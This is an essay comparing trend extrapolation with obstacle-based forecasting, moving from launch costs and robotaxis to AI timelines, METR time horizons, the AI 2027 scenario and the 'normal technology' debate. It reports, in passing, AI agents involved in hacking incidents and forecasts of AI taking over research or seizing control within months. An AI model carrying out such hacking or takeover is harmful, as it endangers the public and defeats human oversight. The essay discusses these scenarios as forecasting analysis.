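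The cost of reaching orbit has a longer record. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) compiles data on 4,405 launches by all the main spacefaring countries. The average cost of sending a kilogram to orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025, in 2024 dollars. Each doubling of the total payload launched cut the cost by 21.2 percent on average.

They tested the method by fitting the curve to data up to 2015 and forecasting the next ten years. Actual costs stayed within the best version's margin of error until 2023, and the test suggested that the method tends to underestimate how far costs will fall. The energy models in Meng and colleagues' study also underestimated the fall. In both cases the industry had begun to change faster than its long-run average.

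Terzi and Nicoli's central forecast is a cost of $1,600 per kilogram in 2030 and $300 in 2040. The long-run average, a 21.2 percent fall in cost per doubling of total payload, gives about $3,100 in 2030 and $2,000 in 2040 if total payload grows by about 13.3 percent a year, as in their central case. Costs have fallen faster since the Cold War, by about 44 percent per doubling, but that rate still gives about $2,300 and $800. The central forecast therefore seems to depend on the even steeper fall of recent years, and the choice of years to fit changes the 2040 figure by a factor of nearly seven.

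The recent cost trend also reflects the success of very few rockets. Within a family of rockets, costs fell by only about 6 percent per doubling. Over the past three decades, more of the saving came from customers moving their payloads to cheaper rockets. Customers can switch to Falcon 9 only once, so a forecaster who expects another such saving needs to say which new rocket will provide it. Starship is the obvious candidate, and the cost trend therefore depends partly on a rocket that is still unfinished.

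### Scoring old forecasts

In 2002, Albright reviewed the innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in all other fields. Albright suggested that accurate long-range forecasts were possible in computing and communications because their cost and capability were already following steady trends by 1967.

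*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found a similar difference. It examined 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources, nearly all written in the 1990s, including a US Army project, a policy report and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. The average score was 0.76. Statements about information, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about physical equipment, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

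These scores are high partly because the test was generous. A technology counted if a finished system had passed its tests, if a company offered it for sale or if any advanced country was using it, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because the number of weapons an army buys depends on politics and war. Robotaxis met this standard by 2020, when Waymo opened its small service in Chandler. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, left out vague statements and did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed.

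Kott and Perconti's study gave the same credit to a technology that arrived in 2001 as to one that arrived in 2019. They also describe a stricter test by Fye, Mullins and colleagues (2013), in which each forecast named a year and succeeded only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side. A ten-year forecast therefore had to be right to within three years. About 38 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did, even though the longer ones had wider windows. Predicting that a technology will exist by some distant year is evidently much easier than predicting when it will appear.

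Fye and colleagues also compared methods and found that quantitative forecasts were the most accurate about when events would happen, while experts did best at predicting whether they would happen at all. This is consistent with using trends to forecast when a technology will be deployed and obstacles to forecast whether it will be. But quantitative methods may have been applied to easier questions, because forecasters can use them only where they have data. Quantitative methods also include more than trend extrapolation, and experts don't always list obstacles.

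Science journalism has a weaker record. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges the breakthrough predictions in MIT's magazine *Technology Review* to be poor. It suggests that the magazine focused too much on new scientific results, and that forecasters might do better to watch how quickly a technology is improving. Computer chips, for example, improved rapidly for decades and made many other products practical.

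### Identical modules and custom projects

Albright's explanation doesn't account for why some technologies have steady trends and others don't. Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt proposed an answer based on two features of a technology. Design complexity is how much a technology's parts depend on one another, so that changing one means changing others. The need for customisation is how much each unit must be adapted to its site, users or local rules.

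Solar modules have a simple design and need little customisation, because a factory can make identical modules for almost any country. A nuclear plant has a very complex design. Dams are highly customised because each has to fit its valley. Wind turbines fall in between, since sites differ but a few standard classes of turbine suit most of them. Makers of simple, standard products can try an improvement and soon repeat it in thousands of units. Developers of large custom projects wait years for each result, and what they learn may not apply to the next site.

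Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030 show the same pattern. Their models gave lower costs than the experts did for more modular technologies (those assembled from many small, similar units) and higher costs for less modular ones.

Sievert and colleagues used this typology to turn experts' ratings into learning rates for technologies with little or no cost record. They give each main component its own range of likely learning rates, taken from established technologies with similar ratings, then apply Wright's law to each component and add up the costs.

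Treating the components separately can change a forecast substantially. Suppose a plant costs $100, half for standard equipment whose cost falls by 20 percent per doubling and half for work on site that never gets cheaper. After ten doublings, the equipment costs about $5 and the whole plant $55. A forecaster who applied the average rate of 10 percent to the whole plant would predict $35.

*The structure of technological learning* found a similar problem with electrolysers. Forecasters can assume that makers of different designs in different countries all learn from one another, or that each group learns mostly from its own production. Both assumptions are defensible while few electrolysers exist, but they produce very different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate. A longer record would help show which is right.

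### Conditions that favour each method

The table below draws on these cases and on the robotaxi forecasts. No study has tested the conditions together, so they are a starting point for choosing a method. They can favour different methods for the same technology. Electric cars have a long record, are made in factories and spread gradually, but American sales fell when the tax credits ended. One unfavourable condition can make a trend misleading for predicting a deployment date.

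Lists of obstacles work well for forecasts a few years ahead, because forecasters can often find out how long a permit takes or how many vehicles a factory will deliver. They work less well over longer periods, because people may find new ways round an obstacle and new obstacles appear. In hindcasts, cost trends have been useful up to 20 years ahead if forecasters give the full range of forecast costs.

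| Condition | Favours extending a trend | Favours listing obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Length of record | Production has doubled at least three times since the data began, as with solar modules | The product has few or no users, as with Starship in 2018 |
| Modularity | Factories make many nearly identical units, as with batteries | Each project needs its own design or site work, as with geothermal plants |
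| Threshold or gradual event | The forecast concerns a price or quantity that changes a little each year, such as the cost of reaching orbit | The forecast concerns a single step, such as a first flight or a new law |
| Need for permission | People can make and buy the product under existing rules | A regulator or legislature can block the product or greatly change its price, as with robotaxis and American electric cars |
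| Horizon | Up to about 20 years for costs, with a range that widens each year | A few years for a full list, or longer for a no-earlier-than date based on one unavoidable step |

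## Trends and obstacles in forecasts of AI

AI software has a long record of measured improvement, and a company can copy it at almost no cost, so extending trends seems a suitable way to forecast its deployment. But a hospital can't use a new model just because it scores well on a test, and many firms would have to change how they work before AI helped them much. Forecasters who mainly extend trends and those who expect long delays now differ by about twenty years on when roughly the same event will happen.

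### METR's time horizons

AI forecasters most often extend a trend from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

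METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's time horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, which on this curve is *h* × 0.25^(1/*β*). With *β* = 1, a model with a horizon of eight hours would have an 80 percent horizon of only two.

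The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with a best horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months, but this is only a rough check because the two horizons were measured on different tasks.

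METR has had trouble making tasks long enough. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By May it was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

Another criticism, made by Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, is that the tasks are contrived and the sample of people is small and biased. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. It also agrees that its testers know no more about a project than a new employee would. If these problems made every human time three times too long, every horizon would also be three times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would mislead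 forecasters only if models were improving faster on clean tasks than on messy ones.

There are signs that AI lags on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress sped up after the first reasoning models of 2024, but warned that it may have sped up less on such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's newer tests. In one, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

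### From a time horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, turns trends like this one into dates. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecaster decides what horizon *h** would be enough and extends the trend from today's horizon *h*₀. With a constant doubling time *T*, the wait is

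*T* × log₂(*h**/*h*₀)

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's April estimates of a four-month doubling time and a required 80 percent horizon of one year. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the best model of early 2026 had an 80 percent horizon of about four hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon has to double nine times, which takes three years and gives a date in early 2029. Kokotajlo's previous assumptions, a doubling time of 5.5 months and a required horizon of three years, give late 2030.

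His actual median in April was mid-2028, because the group's model allows the doublings to speed up. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, nine doublings take two years rather than three, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Forecasters disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up, and the past data can't settle it.

The group was also unsure what horizon would be enough, so in August it gave more weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo thought AI was making them twice as fast, the gain (the uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months, and an automated coder would need an uplift of about 20. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. The required uplift is clearer than the required time horizon, but the current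 uplift is much harder to measure. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls in October that the company's newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

In April 2025 Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. The scenario included enough numbers for the group to grade it later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that, overall, the measured quantities had moved about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario.

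The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that models would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's horizons were growing at 104 percent of the pace predicted by the forecasters' model, but 66 percent of the pace in the graph they originally published, which contained an error. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75 percent of the predicted pace, but seven of them were about computing power, so the forecasters averaged by category.

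In the scenario, the takeover of research begins 1.75 years after publication and ends a year later. At 65 percent of that pace, it would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. In August 2026 the group raised its grade to about 75 percent, within a range of 70 to 90. The group may be biased in grading its own forecast, but few other forecasters have published enough detail for anyone to grade theirs.

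The group's medians became later during 2025. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder then became earlier, moving from late 2029 to mid-2028 between January and April 2026. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given such a researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

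The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied the company for 11 weeks and found that, on Anthropic's own index of test scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that the use of AI explained about 80 percent of the extra speed, which means AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 percent even in the group's most aggressive model.

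Such a big surprise is a reason to move the date, but also to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods extend roughly a year of data from a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Outsiders can't examine the evidence closely, since Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

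### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

A larger test of short-range AI forecasting comes from a survey in which 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
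| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of the test scores were fairly close to the forecasts. Of the tests, Cybench had the largest miss. Some forecasters had reasoned that its tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend, and others had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people.

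Revenue is the best measure of deployment in the survey, and forecasters underestimated it by almost half. Many had assumed that it would double or triple in a year. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, still gives only $19 billion, which is too low. These forecasters were unusually confident about AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Yet they underestimated spending on AI, so deployment does not always lag behind forecasts while capability keeps up with them.

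The survey can't show whose long-range dates are right, because people who expected such machines by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected them later. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for long delays is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the economy at the speed at which people and institutions adapt to it. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal technologies.

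*AI as Normal Technology* divides the process from invention to diffusion into stages that run at different speeds. Narayanan's slides based on the essay give an example of each. Invention produces a method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as an editor that writes code. Diffusion begins with early adopters, such as individuals who use AI to make simple apps, and continues as people adapt what they do to the technology. METR's time horizons measure progress only in invention, so a trend in them can be perfectly accurate without predicting when diffusion will happen.

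Narayanan and Kapoor claim that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators limit how fast it is adopted. They add that exam results are poor evidence of economic effects, because a test can measure progress in methods without showing whether a product is useful. Both claims fit what happened with factory electrification, but a lag of decades is hard to test so soon after the models appeared.

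*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 reply to critics, argues that nobody can predict a technology's social effects from the technology alone, because they depend on how people use it. For instance, most observers did not foresee how many people would form attachments to AI companions. According to a summary by daily.dev, the guide also argues that having instant access to a tool is different from using it well. The guide says it is hard to compromise with supporters of *AI 2027* because the two sides disagree about what causes what.

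*AI is Not Normal Technology*, one critic's outline, helps show where Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the *AI 2027* scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor think "superintelligence", as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea, and they expect people and organisations to stay in control. *AI 2027* depends on AI that can do the research, planning and reorganising itself. If such AI is possible, some of the speed limits in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay apply only until it exists.

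### The radiologists who kept their jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within about five years, or perhaps ten. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital that adopted AI enthusiastically, now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Hinton has since withdrawn the forecast.

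Given the 250 models, Hinton seems to have been right that AI would become useful in radiology, but his forecast about jobs was wrong. A 55 percent rise over nine years is about 5 percent a year, so the hospital's demand for radiologists kept growing while the software spread. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's work, and a hospital that can read scans faster may also order more of them.

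These figures come from one rich hospital, which can't represent a whole profession, and they predate the latest models. They still show the risk of converting a test score directly into a date for replacing workers. In 2016, a list of a radiologist's other duties would have been more useful than a better curve of image-recognition scores.

### Fast progress and uneven use

Four years after the release of ChatGPT, about a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it every day. At the other extreme, Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that its model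 Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September.

This is fast compared with the spread of electric motors, but most of the use is light. AI wrote nine tenths of Anthropic's code, yet the company's progress only roughly doubled, because research also involves choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the research goes only twice as fast.

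The most detailed figures on how well AI does real work come from OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those involving writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

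Naam uses these figures to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. He calculates that AI at OpenAI reaches 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and AI at Google only on tasks of about nine minutes. Estimates from benchmark trends are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied.

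The growth rate depends heavily on the success rate one chooses. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, with three and six hours as rough typical lengths, gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with 50% success | About 55 minutes | About 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Tasks with 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 17 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, a little slower than METR's trend, while the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. The 80 percent figures are less certain because they lie far outside the range of the data. Researchers may also give the models harder work as they improve, which would hide some of the progress. But if the pattern is real, AI is quickly learning to do longer tasks some of the time and only slowly learning to do short ones reliably.

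### The ten conditions, three years on

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities in 2023 to get a 0.4 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043. Some of their obstacles have shrunk a great deal since then. The revised figures below are rough judgments, and each assumes that the conditions above it have been met:

| Condition | 2023 estimate | Revised estimate | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
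| Algorithms | 60% | 97% | Much smaller obstacle |
| Learning faster than people | 40% | 95% | Much smaller obstacle |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 90% | Much smaller obstacle |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 75% | Largely remains |
| Chips and power | 46% | 75% | Smaller, but remains |
| Regulation | 70% | 70% | Remains |
| Delays caused by AI itself | 90% | 85% | Slightly larger obstacle |
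| Wars | 70% | 87% | Less time at risk |
| Pandemics | 90% | 96% | Less time at risk |
| Depressions | 95% | 98% | Less time at risk |

The product is now 23 percent. The first three conditions raise it by a factor of about 22, and the other seven together raise it by a factor of less than three. For a reader who thinks AI can be transformative without robots, the product is 30 percent.

Progress on algorithms is clear from the time horizons, although AI's judgment still lags behind its coding. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three successive models between July and October. This weakens the worry that AI might need decades of practice in a fixed order, as a human expert does. Slow practice may still matter for physical skills and for decisions whose results take years to appear.

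Costs have turned out far lower than the estimate based on the human brain, which implied at least $250,000 an hour for computing in 2023. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or $300 an hour over an eight-hour day. That is above the $25 limit, but the limit was for the work of one person, and a researcher may run many agents at once. The figure does not show that AI can do all of a person's work at that price, but it makes the lowest estimates of the computing required look much more likely than they were under the even spread that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used.

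Robots and chip factories still take years to build, however capable the software is. Politics is harder to predict. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown after AI agents were involved in several hacking incidents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. A pause would have to be very long to delay AI past 2043, so the estimate for regulation is unchanged.

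The revised figures for wars, pandemics and depressions spread the original risks evenly over 20 years and rest on the assumption that success, if it comes, will take about eight more years.

### Will AI meet the delays that driving met?

In 2018, Timothy B. Lee thought that large-scale robotaxi service was close. He later cited this mistake as a reason to doubt aggressive AI timelines. The parallel is a serious one because driverless cars gave faultless demonstrations years before they were reliable, and OpenAI's figures suggest a similar gap between what agents can sometimes do and what they do reliably.

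However, unreliable software is much more useful than an unreliable car. A programmer can run code, see that it fails and throw it away, so an agent that succeeds 46 percent of the time may still save hours, whereas a taxi that completes 46 percent of its journeys is worthless. An AI company also doesn't need a city permit or a new fleet to give its latest model to its own engineers. These differences apply to work that people can easily check and undo, but they offer little help in surgery or any other job where a mistake does harm before anyone notices.

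Paul Christiano lost about a dozen bets on robotaxis but still makes bold forecasts about AI. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that in November Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) describes such near dates as outliers even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom think the danger is more likely a few years away.

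AI might also differ from cars by removing some of its own obstacles. Better AI models already help to build their successors, which better robotaxis don't do. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three stages: better models do more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces better models. Suppose one improvement leads, through all three stages, to another that is *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.8, the gains shrink each time and add up to five times the first one. If *k* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it.

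Davidson thinks METR's report makes the first stage look much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure about the second, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and more AI labour doesn't supply it. Progress has roughly doubled in speed without hitting that limit, which rules out the strongest version of the objection, but a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind several times during the study and had little confidence in this conclusion. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration, in which case *k* is lower than it looks.

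The loop also helps only with obstacles that research can remove. It may produce better algorithms, cheaper computing and eventually better robots. It can't make a medical regulator approve a product or a hospital trust one, though stronger evidence of safety would help with both. AI research could therefore speed up dramatically while medicine and transport changed at a pace closer to usual.

### What the rival dates refer to

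Much of the public argument compares dates for different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| thezvi, November 2026 | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
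| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | AI and robots in use at scale for nearly all valuable tasks, at $25 an hour or less | 0.4% by 2043 |

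The institute's figures come from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

Definitions explain some of these gaps. Software that replaces the researchers at one company is a much smaller change than machines that do nearly all valuable work everywhere, and it could come many years earlier. But definitions can't explain the gap between the institute's panel and Lifland and colleagues' forecast for AI that surpasses top experts. Both forecasts concern when AI will be able to do mental work, not when it will spread through the economy. The panel's standard is easier in one way, since its AI has to beat only 90th-percentile professionals. It is stricter in another, since it covers "every occupation" rather than "virtually all tasks", but that difference probably doesn't account for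 twenty years.

The forecasts differ partly because they were made at different times. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic, and some of its members would presumably give earlier dates now. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The remaining disagreement is about whether progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to tasks without them. The newest evidence is mixed. A median of 2047 looks too late for mental work that people can check, but 2027 looks too early for AI to match every kind of expert judgment.
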